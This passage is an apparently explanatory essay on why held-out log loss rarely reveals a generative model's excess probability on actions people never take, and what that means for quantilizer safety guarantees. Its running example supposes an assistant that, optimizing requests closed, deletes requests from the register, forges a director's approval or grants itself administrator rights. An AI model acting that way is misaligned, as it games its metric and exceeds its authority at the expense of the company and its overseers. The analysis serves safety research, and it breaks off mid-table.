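# Why held-out log-likelihood rarely detects a generative model's overestimated rare probabilities

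## What does held-out log-likelihood measure, and why would a quantilizer depend on it?

A generative model of human behaviour is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns a probability for each action a person might take next. Developers fit it to records of what people did. The trained model can then produce new actions by sampling from these probabilities. Language models are the most familiar example, where the action is writing the next word of a text.

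Developers usually check such a model by measuring its held-out log-likelihood. They keep some of the records out of training, compute the probability that the trained model gives to each action in those records, and average the logarithms of these probabilities. A model scores well if it gave high probability to the actions people took.

The check matters more when someone builds an agent on the model. One proposal from AI safety, the quantilizer, draws actions from a model of human behaviour and picks one of the best, on the theory that what people ordinarily do is seldom disastrous. The agent's safety depends on how much probability the model gives to actions people do not take, and the records contain no examples of those actions.

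### Log loss and the entropy floor

P is the human distribution, the true probabilities with which people choose actions in a given context, and Q is the imitator, the model that developers train to reproduce P. Researchers can't inspect P and have only samples from it, which are things people did. Because Q is software, they can read its probabilities directly.

When a person takes action a, the log loss of Q is −ln Q(a), the negative natural logarithm of the probability Q gave to a, measured in nats. The loss is zero if Q gave the action probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave one half, 4.61 if it gave one in a hundred, and infinite if it gave zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the training records. The held-out test computes the same average over fresh records, because a large enough model can lower its loss on the training records by memorizing them.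 Average log-likelihood is average log loss with the sign reversed.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure on a large scale in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. They counted the loss only on the words that recorded a participant's choice. They trained the model on nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the remaining tenth. On that tenth, the average loss was 0.58 nats for the original Llama and 0.44 for the fine-tuned model, which means the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to participants' actual choices rose from 0.56 to 0.64.

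A figure such as 0.44 mixes two quantities, and two lines of algebra separate them. If people draw their actions from P, the expected log loss of Q is

Σ P(a) ln(1/Q(a))

= Σ P(a) ln(1/P(a)) + Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

The first sum on the second line is the entropy of P, which does not depend on Q. This entropy floor is the expected log loss of P itself, the lowest that any model can reach in expectation. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), or forward KL, which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over samples from Q instead of P and in general has a different value.

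For example, suppose an office clerk can approve an expense claim, ask for a receipt, or reject the claim.

| Action | P | Q | Loss under P (nats) | Loss under Q (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.609 | 1.204 |
| Reject | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Average, weighted by P | | | 0.802 | 0.829 |

The floor is 0.802 nats, Q scores 0.829, and the forward KL is the difference, 0.027. Q does better than P when the clerk asks for a receipt, but that happens only one time in five. Q does worse on approvals, which are much more common, and this outweighs the gain. Both averages weight each action by how often people take it.

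Forward KL is never negative, so no forecast has a better expected log loss than the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution ties with it. Log loss is strictly proper, as are many other scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, associate every scoring rule with an entropy and a divergence, which for the log score are the two sums above. Propriety determines which forecast is best, but not how much worse a slightly wrong forecast will score.

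For human behaviour, the floor is also unknown. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that a model's loss on a word does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. Psychologists estimate the floor from above by training strong predictors and seeing where they stop improving, and they call this estimate of the best achievable prediction a noise ceiling. To find one, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models on Psych-101. The eight that they could compare most cleanly, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats on a common set of 38 tasks, as did their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. That looks like a floor, but Oh and Gobet concede that it may instead be a limit of the training method, which could be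 missing structure in the data.

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, fitted a compact memory model to about seven million choices and compared it with a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, of matched configuration. The summed loss on held-out sessions was 262,572 for the memory model and 329,043 for the Transformer. The Transformer's loss was therefore well above the lowest achievable loss, but its score alone did not show this. Binz and Schulz also call a good fit to human choices necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition, and they simulated their model to see whether it reproduced known effects. Someone who wants to build an agent on a model that imitates people has even more reason to check what the score doesn't measure.

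### The quantilizer and its guarantee

An agent that picks the action with the highest score will exploit whatever its designers forgot to include in the score. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and scored points by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost, without finishing the race. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder form of optimization in a 2016 workshop paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

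A quantilizer takes a score for each action, a base distribution B over actions and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score and samples from B restricted to the top-scoring actions that together hold a share q of B's probability. Each action a above the cut-off therefore has probability B(a)/q, actions below it have probability zero, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer samples from B itself, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under B.

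Suppose the base distribution is the clerk's true probabilities from the table, and the score is the money the office saves this week. Rejecting a claim then scores highest, asking for a receipt second and approving lowest. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 rejects the claim with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, asks for a receipt with probability 0.6, and never approves. Rejecting is therefore four times as likely as under the base distribution, and asking for a receipt is three times as likely.

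Four is the most that q = 0.25 permits. In general no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, and the guarantee follows directly. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the score omits, with c(a) never negative, and let S be the quantilizer's distribution. Since S(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action,

Σ S(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing directly from the base, or ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If an average action from the base does $5 of unnoticed damage, the 0.1-quantilizer does at most $50 on average. The idea is attractive because this bound holds even if nobody knows c. Taylor also proved that no other agent under the same cap achieves a higher expected score.

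Requiring c to be non-negative is restrictive because it means that an action can be much worse than its score but not better. Carey relaxes this by allowing hidden benefits up to a fixed limit, and shows that once hidden effects are unbounded in both directions, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. Ordinary actions may have large good and bad consequences that cancel on average, and selecting by score can keep the bad consequences and lose the good ones. MIRI also mentions this weakness, along with poor behaviour in repeated games.

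### A learned model as the base

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution, because its expected harm can be up to 1/q times the base's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where someone who picks at random will very likely get a good one. It then raises the question of where such trusted distributions would come from.

The usual proposal is to take a quantilizer's base distribution from human behavior. MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. An agent told to reduce cancer rates might find that it can do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, but hardly anybody would act that way, so the base distribution gives the plan little probability. Carey's *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this to work more widely. People who write down a score may forget some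 possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures they leave out of the score should therefore mostly be ones that people rarely commit.

However, no one can write down the distribution of human conduct, so Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, proposes learning it by training a generative model on text by humans, then prompting it to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and is about to describe how. In *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor reports a similar suggestion to estimate the actions a human would take. To quantilize, Jermyn would draw 1/q samples from the model and return the one with the best score. This differs slightly from the procedure above, but the same cap holds, because the agent can return an action only if it is among the 1/q draws, and the chance of that is at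 most 1/q times its chance in a single draw.

Jermyn is not enthusiastic about the result, because the further the agent selects, the more it favours outputs that are improbable under the model, and some of those may be ones no human would produce. The reference entry *Quantilization* likewise describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But optimizing against a learned model of people is common practice. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers of leading language models train them to earn reward under a penalty for straying from a base model that only predicts. The paper describes quantilization as a close relative of this method.

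With a learned base, the inequality is S(a) ≤ Q(a)/q. The designers wanted S(a) ≤ P(a)/q, because they had reason to trust P, the conduct of actual people, but the proof does not involve P. Where Q overestimates the probability of an action, the cap on that action is too loose by the same factor. If people never take the action, the cap should be zero. Carey encountered a version of this problem when testing quantilizers on simple control tasks and a pinball video game. The programs had only samples of human play to learn from, not the base distribution, and Carey lists this among the sources of error that may undermine the theoretical guarantee.

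So the designers need evidence that Q is close to P, and normally that evidence is the held-out log loss, which is the forward KL plus the unknown entropy of P. Cohen and colleagues make the corresponding point about training, that an imitator of a trusted policy can be counted on only to make the forward KL small, which here is the divergence of the trusted policy from the imitator.

### The standard example

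For example, an assistant might handle a company's administrative requests, such as invoices, employees' requests for access to shared folders, and suppliers' questions about late payments. The developers trained Q on years of records of how the company's clerks handled such requests. P gives the probabilities that the clerks pay, ask for a missing document, pass the matter on, or refuse.

Let A be a set of actions that the clerks never take. They never delete a request from the register so that it counts as closed, for instance, or approve an invoice under a director's name, or give their own account administrator rights. P therefore puts no probability on A. Suppose that Q is a perfect copy of P except for one small error:

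Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, with ε = 0.001,

where R is some distribution that lies wholly on A. In 999 draws out of 1,000, on average, Q behaves exactly as a clerk would. In the remaining one it does something from A. The excess mass, meaning the probability that Q puts on a set of actions beyond what P puts there, is 0.001 for A. Every ordinary action has 99.9% of its true probability, and the proportions among ordinary actions are exactly right.

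The example includes only one error to keep the arithmetic simple. A real imitator would also misestimate the probabilities of ordinary actions, by different amounts for different requests.

The company now wants the assistant to be faster than the clerks, and scores it by the number of requests it closes. Some actions in A score very well because deleting a request counts as closing it, and a quantilizer with Q as its base selects from the highest-scoring actions. The developers don't know ε or A. They have Q and a file of held-out requests, with the action a clerk took on each. None of those actions is in A. Would the average log loss on that file give the developers any reason to suspect that one draw in a thousand from Q is something no clerk would do?

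## How much does log loss charge for probability placed on actions people never take?

The probability that Q places on A comes out of the ordinary actions, each of which keeps a share 1 − ε of its true probability. Whichever action a clerk takes, the log loss of Q is therefore

−ln((1 − ε)P(a)) = −ln P(a) − ln(1 − ε).

The first term on the right is the log loss of P, so the forward KL is the second term, −ln(1 − ε). For small ε, this is almost exactly ε. With ε = 0.001, it is 0.0010005 nats. Fine-tuning on Psych-101 lowered Llama's loss by 0.14 nats, 140 times as much.

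The result does not depend on the distribution R. Log loss rises by 0.001 nats whether Q puts the whole excess on deleting requests from the register or spreads it over a million harmless oddities, such as answering a supplier in verse. This is because log loss uses only the probability of the action that occurred. Statisticians call such a scoring rule local, and Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that log loss is essentially the only strictly proper rule with this property. Since clerks never take an action in A, the loss depends on the 0.1% missing from the ordinary actions and not on how Q divides it within A.

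The cost stays the same when Q makes other mistakes too. Let Q′ be Q with A removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. For any Q that gives A a total probability of ε,

KL(P‖Q) = −ln(1 − ε) + KL(P‖Q′).

A realistic imitator will misjudge, for example, how often clerks ask for a missing document, and the second term accounts for that error. The excess adds a further 0.001 nats.

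Units matter when an action is a long text, because developers of language models usually report loss per token (a word or piece of a word). If one in a thousand of Q's letters is something no clerk would write, this adds 0.001 nats to the loss per letter, or two millionths of a nat per token for a letter of 500 tokens. If Q instead produces an implausible token one time in a thousand, this adds 0.001 nats per token and 0.5 nats per letter, and 39% of its letters contain an error. Aboulalaâ uses 3% per token as an illustrative figure. At that rate, practically every text of 500 tokens would contain an implausible token, and the loss would rise by 0.03 nats per token.

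### Are underestimates really so much more expensive?

Suppose now that the clerks refer one request in a thousand to the legal department, and that Q gives this action a probability δ that is far too low. If Q has the proportions among all other actions right, its forward KL is

0.001 ln(0.001/δ) + 0.999 ln(0.999/(1 − δ)).

As δ approaches zero, the second term approaches about −0.001 while the first grows without limit. At δ = 0 the excess loss is infinite, and a single referral in the held-out file would make the average loss infinite too. But for positive δ the excess loss grows slowly. It is 0.0059 nats at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 0.020 at 10⁻¹², and it reaches one nat only when δ is about 10⁻⁴³⁸.

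A model that places total probability ε on actions people never take incurs a log-loss penalty of −ln(1 − ε), which is small but not zero. The penalty arises because probabilities sum to one, so the model has less probability left for the actions people do take. Machine learning researchers often describe a stark difference between this error and that of missing actions people do take. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, write that forward KL assigns an "extremely high cost" to a generator that misses parts of the data and an "extremely low cost" to one that produces fake-looking samples. Aboulalaâ goes further and finds "zero penalty" for probability placed where the data have none. This is correct for the individual terms of those actions, since P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) is zero when P(a) is zero, but it leaves out the increase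 in the terms for the actions people take.

The claim about underestimates needs more correction. If an action has true probability 10⁻⁶ and the model gives it 10⁻³, expected log loss rises by 0.00099 nats. If the true probability is 10⁻³ and the model gives 10⁻⁶, it rises by the 0.0059 nats computed above. The penalty for the underestimate is about six times as large, a good deal smaller difference than "extremely high" and "extremely low" suggest.

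Even this comparison favours the common claim, because the two actions differ a thousandfold in how often people take them. A fairer test fixes the true probability at m and lets the model be wrong by a factor k in either direction. As long as m and km are both small, the costs are approximately

m(k − 1 − ln k) for an overestimate, where the model gives km,

m(ln k − 1 + 1/k) for an underestimate, where the model gives m/k.

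The logarithmic term comes from the fraction m of occasions when people take the action. On those occasions, the loss is ln k lower if the model overestimated the action's probability by a factor of k, and ln k higher if it underestimated it by the same factor. The remaining terms come from all the other actions, whose total probability falls by (k − 1)m when the model overestimates and rises by (1 − 1/k)m when it underestimates.

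| Error factor k | Cost of overestimate | Cost of underestimate | Overestimate, per unit of misplaced probability | Underestimate, per unit of misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31m | 0.19m | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 6.7m | 1.4m | 0.74 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 94m | 3.6m | 0.95 | 3.65 |
| 1,000 | 992m | 5.9m | 0.99 | 5.91 |

For an equal error factor, then, an overestimate raises log loss more than an underestimate does, though someone taught that log loss penalizes overestimates lightly would expect the reverse. If clerks refer one request in a thousand to the legal department, a model that assigns referral a probability of one in a hundred adds 0.0067 nats to the expected log loss per request, while a model that assigns one in ten thousand adds 0.0014.

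The last two columns, which divide each increase in log loss by the amount of misplaced probability, show the part of the claim that holds. A small excess never raises log loss by much more than one nat per unit of misplaced probability, however large the error factor. Moving 0.001 of probability onto actions that people almost never take raises log loss by at most about 0.001 nats, whether it makes those actions a thousand or a billion times too likely. Leaving out actions that people take one time in a thousand also misplaces 0.001 of probability, but the resulting increase in log loss has no upper limit.

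If a model overestimates an action's probability by a factor of k, a quantilizer's cap on that action loosens by the same factor. Log loss limits roughly the product km, where m is the probability that people take the action, but not k itself. A model with a good score can therefore overestimate rarer actions by larger factors.

### A mixture of 99% noise

An excess far larger than 0.001 can also go unnoticed if the total loss is large enough. In *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) give an extreme example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. They mix a good model of photographs, p, with a very poor one, q, such as white noise, to form 0.01p + 0.99q. About 99 of every hundred images sampled from this mixture are noise. But the mixture gives every real photograph at least a hundredth of the density that p gives it, so its log loss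 exceeds that of p by at most −ln(1 − ε) = ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, with ε = 0.99.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A ranking by log-likelihood could therefore easily place the mixture above a slightly weaker model that never produces noise. Theis and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which q reproduces training images. The mixture then generates convincing pictures 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood again changes by no more than 4.61 nats. They conclude that log-likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent.

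How noticeable the extra loss is depends largely on the size of the object being modeled. The fine-tuned model's loss on the choices in Psych-101 averaged 0.44 nats, so an additional 4.61 nats would be obvious. For an imitator that picks from a short list of actions, only a small excess could therefore go unnoticed. A much larger excess could go unnoticed in a model that writes whole documents, each with a loss of hundreds or thousands of nats.

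The mixture in Theis and colleagues' example would still do well at filling in the missing part of a photograph or naming what is in it, so they do not take the example to discredit log-likelihood. Given a real photograph, Bayes' rule assigns almost all the weight to p, because noise would almost never produce such an image, and the poor component then has almost no effect on the answer. Log-likelihood suits tasks like these, in which the model interprets a real image it is given. The problem arises when someone draws samples from the model, as a quantilizer does.

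### Spare probability as a hedge

An excess of probability adds a limited amount to log loss, while an omission can add an unlimited amount, so a modeller who is unsure whether people ever take some action does well to give it a little probability. Suppose the evidence leaves a 90% chance that clerks never take the actions in A and a 10% chance that they take them in 1% of requests. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is the average of the two possibilities, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Compared with that forecast, giving A only 10⁻⁶ would lower log loss by 0.001 nats if clerks never take these actions and raise it by 0.068 nats if they do. So the 0.001 in the standard example may be the best forecast anyone could have made from the evidence, even though there is a 90% chance that all of it is excess.

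Cohen and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations, an ideal Bayesian imitator has to give meaningful probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. They also give a two-action version of the standard example, in which a trusted person never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a small probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, and the person's divergence from the imitator is tiny, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

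Developers of language models adopted this hedge long before neural networks became common. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting how often each sequence occurs in a training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a text that contains "party on" twenty times but never "party on Tuesday". Raw counts give "Tuesday" a probability of zero after "party on", which is clearly too low. If "party on Stan" occurs once, they give "Stan" one twentieth, which is probably far too high. Smoothing methods take some probability away from the sequences that did occur and give it to others. The simplest method averages the predictions from two words of context, one word and none, then mixes in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary so that no word has zero probability. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*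 (2017) describes the aim as keeping every word's probability above some positive ε in every context, so that no test text can produce an infinite loss.

Placing probability on actions people never take raises log loss very little. Goodman used a vocabulary of 58,546 words. Mixing in a uniform distribution over those words with a weight of 0.001 raises the loss on any word by at most 0.001 nats. It also gives a word that the rest of the model had ruled out a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, so if that word appears in the test text, the loss on it is 17.9 nats instead of infinity. Very few of the 58,546 words can sensibly follow "party on", so most of the 0.001 goes to words that cannot.

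The Good–Turing estimate is a good way to decide how large the reserve should be. It sets the total probability of everything not yet seen equal to the share of the training text that consists of sequences seen exactly once. If a thousandth of the clerks' recorded actions were of a kind that occurs only once in the records, the estimated probability that the next action is of a new kind would be 0.001. The estimate doesn't determine how to divide that probability among the new kinds. Goodman describes how an older method, Katz smoothing, gives a fairly high probability to "Francisco" after "on", because "Francisco" is a common word, although it hardly ever follows anything except "San". Kneser–Ney smoothing avoids this mistake by counting how many different words "Francisco" follows. It beat the other methods in the comparisons that Goodman reports, so a better allocation of the reserve among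 things that people might say does improve log loss. But log loss doesn't depend on how a given amount of probability is divided among things that nobody says.

Hedging lowers the loss even more when the records contain errors. Suppose someone mistyped an entry, so that the training file shows an action no clerk took. If Q gives this action a probability of 10⁻⁹, the loss on that one record is 20.7 nats, as much as the standard example's excess adds over 20,000 records. *MixCE* (2023) reports that Kang and Hashimoto objected to maximum likelihood in 2020 because, to cover noisy examples, a model has to put appreciable probability where P has none. They proposed dropping the examples with the highest loss during training.

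### Mode-covering

Some models instead overestimate rare actions because no setting of their parameters can match P. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin, 2026) gives a small example for language models that fill in several words at once. The true completions of a sentence are "I am" with probability 0.4, "he is" with 0.35 and "she is" with 0.25, but the model has to choose the two words independently. Its log loss is lowest when each word has the right frequency on its own, so it writes "am" 40% of the time and "is" 60% of the time, whatever the first word is. It therefore produces "I is", "he am" or "she am" with a total probability of 0.48.

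The forward KL of this model is 0.67 nats, and 0.65 of that, −ln(1 − 0.48), comes from the ungrammatical output. A model of the same form could cut its ungrammatical output to 2% by choosing "I" and "am" only 1% of the time each, but it would then write "I am" only once in ten thousand attempts. Since people write "I am" 40% of the time, its forward KL would be 3.0 nats. The first model therefore scores much better on log loss, even though 48% of its output is ungrammatical.

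Researchers call this behaviour mode-covering or mass-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) describes it for a model with a single peak fitted to data with several. Minimizing the forward KL gives a model that can generate everything in the data "at the cost of introducing behaviours that are never seen". Suppose half the clerks pay invoices around the 5th of the month and half around the 25th, each group with a standard deviation of one day. The bell curve with the lowest log loss peaks on the 15th and has a standard deviation of ten days. It puts about half its probability between the 8th and the 22nd, although only about one payment in 700 falls there. Minimizing the reverse KL leads to the opposite fault, called mode-seeking, in which the curve fits one group of clerks and gives almost no probability to the other.

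Gushchin and colleagues also limit the penalty for omissions by replacing log loss with (1 − pᵅ)/α, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct completion. This loss never exceeds 1/α and approaches log loss as α goes to zero. At α = 0.5, the best model of the restricted kind produces only "he is" and "she is". The ungrammatical output disappears, but so does "I am", the most common completion. This is good evidence that the unlimited penalty for omissions causes the covering. The capped loss can't replace log loss as a measure of accuracy, though, because it is not proper. Even a model that could represent any distribution would minimize it by exaggerating the probabilities of common completions.

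Mode-covering in this sense happens only when the model cannot match P. Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* that forward and reverse KL have the same minimum when the class of models contains the true distribution, and Huszár likewise calls both consistent. Log loss therefore does not favour the excess in the standard example. Removing the excess would lower the loss, but by only 0.001 nats. A developer who could lower the loss ten times as much by improving the model's predictions of ordinary requests would sensibly do that first.

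Huszár argued that reverse KL would be a better objective for producing realistic samples, though he granted that it is impractical to minimize. Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, reply that his argument assumes access to the true distribution, when modellers have only a finite set of examples. The reverse KL from a model to those examples is infinite if the model can produce anything that is not among them, so minimizing it would rule out generalization. An assistant that imitates clerks must put some probability on actions missing from the records, because next month's requests will need replies that no clerk has written yet, and nobody can tell from the records alone which of the missing actions belong to A.

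*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose the company's assistant asked a clerk to choose for one request in a thousand, picked at random. Its ordinary actions would again have 99.9% of their true probability, so its log loss would be 0.001 nats above that of P. An assistant that deleted those requests instead would have exactly the same log loss.

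## Why does a test set not reveal the excess?

### No record looks wrong

Suppose the developers score Q on 10,000 held-out requests and sort the records by log loss, highest first. If Q badly underestimated the probability of something clerks do, the developers would find it near the top. Clerks refer about one request in a thousand to the legal department, so the test set should contain around ten referrals. If Q gave referrals a probability of 10⁻⁹, its loss on each would be 20.7 nats. The developers could notice what those ten records have in common and correct the model.

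Sorting the records by loss does not reveal the excess on A, because the excess adds the same 0.0010005 nats to every record's loss and leaves their order the same as under P. The records at the top still have large losses because people sometimes do unlikely things. An action that clerks take once in 10,000 requests has a loss of 9.2 nats even under the true probabilities. Text also contains many unlikely events. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) plots the losses of OLMo 2 1B, a language model of about a billion parameters, on individual tokens of web pages and finds a nearly exponential tail of large values.

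The developers could also check calibration, which means checking whether events that Q gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. In the standard example, they happen 70.07% of the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 for Qwen2.5 models. A further 0.07 points would go unnoticed among errors of that size.

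### Nobody knows the floor

In the earlier expense-claims example, the entropy floor was 0.802 nats. A model with an excess of 0.001 and no other error would score 0.803. So would a perfect model of slightly less predictable clerks, whose behaviour had an entropy of 0.803. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell the two apart.

To separate the floor from the excess, the developers would have to know the floor to within a fraction of a thousandth of a nat. A strong predictor's loss gives only an upper limit on the floor, and a lower limit is much harder to obtain. No two requests are quite alike, so the file contains only one action for each context. The file is therefore consistent with a clerk who would always respond to the same request in the same way. In that case the floor would be zero, and all of Q's loss would be excess.

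For long outputs, there is also a mathematical limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on entropy computed from N samples cannot exceed ln 2kN², where k is a constant, if it must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution. With a million letters, this limit is roughly 30 nats, but the log loss of one 500-token letter is hundreds of nats. A single choice among a few actions has an entropy of a nat or two, well below this limit, so the only difficulty there is that contexts don't repeat.

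Researchers have studied the entropy of text longer than that of any other human behaviour, and their estimates differ widely. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of a passage. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) puts the result at about one bit, or 0.69 nats, per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) instead reduces human prose to lower-case letters and spaces, then counts which symbols follow which. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to the falling losses of increasingly large language models and extrapolated to the value at which the curves would level off.

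| Estimate | Text | Nats per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | Printed English | about 0.69 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Prose in a 27-symbol alphabet | 0.53 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Educational web pages, with at most 512 bytes of context | 0.41 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.317 (range 0.260 to 0.334) |

A byte is one character in plain English text, so the units match, but some of the spread comes from differences in the texts and alphabets. The floor is uncertain even for a single collection of text. In the last row, floors of up to 0.352 nats fitted the curves almost as well as 0.317. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped the range at 0.334 because the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. For C4, an older collection of web pages, one of their comparisons assumes a floor of 0.437, even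 though they measured a lower loss, 0.417, for GLM-4.5-Base on C4. They call the uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

The range from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per character is 0.074 nats wide. At about 4.5 characters per token, that is 0.33 nats per token, or about 165 nats for a 500-token letter. By comparison, an excess of one letter in a thousand adds 0.001 nats per letter.

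The floor for text may even be zero. Scheibner and colleagues gave four language models more and more of the preceding text and measured how well they predicted what came next. On web pages, the loss showed no sign of leveling off after about 10,000 characters. They note that this is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero in very long texts. But on poems, the loss did seem to level off. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) adds that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly as texts get longer, so researchers cannot yet say whether the trends they see would continue.

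The developers could try to do without the floor by using the entropy of Q itself, which they can compute. For a perfectly calibrated model, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show, the expected loss equals the average entropy of the model's own forecasts. The excess in the standard example upsets this balance. If R has the same entropy as P, the entropy of Q is higher than its expected loss by

ε ln((1 − ε)/ε) = 0.0069 nats,

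about seven times as much as the excess adds to the loss. The factor is this large because actions in A have very low probabilities, which raise the entropy of Q, while none of them ever occurs in the human records.

Comparing Q's entropy with its loss would be a useful test if Q had no other errors. But slight overconfidence about ordinary actions lowers a model's entropy relative to its loss, which can cancel the difference. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen3 8B was systematically below its loss. For their other three models, entropy and loss agreed closely when the context was long, though they caution that this need not mean the models are close to the truth. In an extreme case given by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a model that ignores the context and gives every word its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but predicts very badly.

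### Four million requests

Suppose that the developers somehow learned the floor exactly. They would still know the expected loss of Q only approximately, because they have a limited number of records and the loss varies from one to the next. The standard error of an average over n independent records is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single record. If σ is 1 nat, an excess of 0.001 nats equals two standard errors when

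n = (2 × 1/0.001)² = 4,000,000.

For the clerk with three possible actions, σ is 0.70 nats under P, and the same calculation gives about 2 million.

Even these numbers are optimistic. A test that flags an excess only above two standard errors misses a true excess of exactly that size half the time. To catch it four times out of five with σ = 1, the developers would need 8 million records. Decisions by the same clerk also tend to resemble each other, so 4 million of these records contain less information than 4 million independent ones. The number of records at which the excess equals two standard errors grows with the inverse square of the excess, so it is 40,000 for ε = 0.01 and 400 million for ε = 0.0001.

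Few collections of human decisions are this large. The held-out tenth of Psych-101, on which Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, should contain about a million choices. With σ = 1, the standard error would be 0.001 nats, as large as the excess. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model's loss on the openings of 10,000 documents as 0.986 nats per byte, with an uncertainty of 0.003.

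Developers of language models can collect far more text than that, which reduces sampling noise. But a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of Q's loss. Without knowing the floor, they still can't tell how much of that loss is excess.

### A comparison without noise

Noise disappears when the developers compare two suitable models on the same records. Let Q′ again be Q with A removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Whatever a clerk did, the loss of Q exceeds that of Q′ by exactly −ln(1 − ε). The loss varies from record to record, but this variation is the same for both models and cancels in the difference, so the developers can measure the full 0.0010005 nats from a single record.

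The main difficulty is that the developers have to know A before they can construct Q′. If they know A, they don't need the comparison, because they can add up the probabilities that Q gives to the actions in A, which total 0.001. They would then need the file only to confirm that clerks don't take these actions, which requires a few thousand records instead of 4 million. If clerks took actions in A as often as Q does, the chance that 3,000 records would contain none of them is 5%.

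A rough guess at A can also help. Suppose the developers group all the actions to which Q gives very low probabilities, and these have a total probability of 1.1% under Q and 1% under P. About 40,000 records would be enough to detect the difference. The developers would then know that Q overestimates rare actions as a group, but not which ones it overestimates. If Q also underestimated some actions in the group, the errors could cancel.

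But they have to define the set before they look at the file. Removing everything from Q that the file doesn't contain always improves the score on that file, because it frees probability for the recorded actions.

Language models are a rare case where researchers know that some outputs have a true probability of exactly zero. A program called a tokenizer always cuts the same text into the same tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "thanks" into a single token, so the sequence "tha", "n", "ks" never occurs in its training data, although it spells the same word. The models still give such sequences some probability, because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero. After the tokens "Hello" and " wor", OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, although Hayase and colleagues show that its tokenizer never produces that token in that position.

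The effect was measured by masking every impossible next token, rescaling the probabilities of the rest, and comparing the losses with and without the mask on English documents from the collection used to train the model.

| | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, original (nats per byte) | 1.056142 | 0.792348 |
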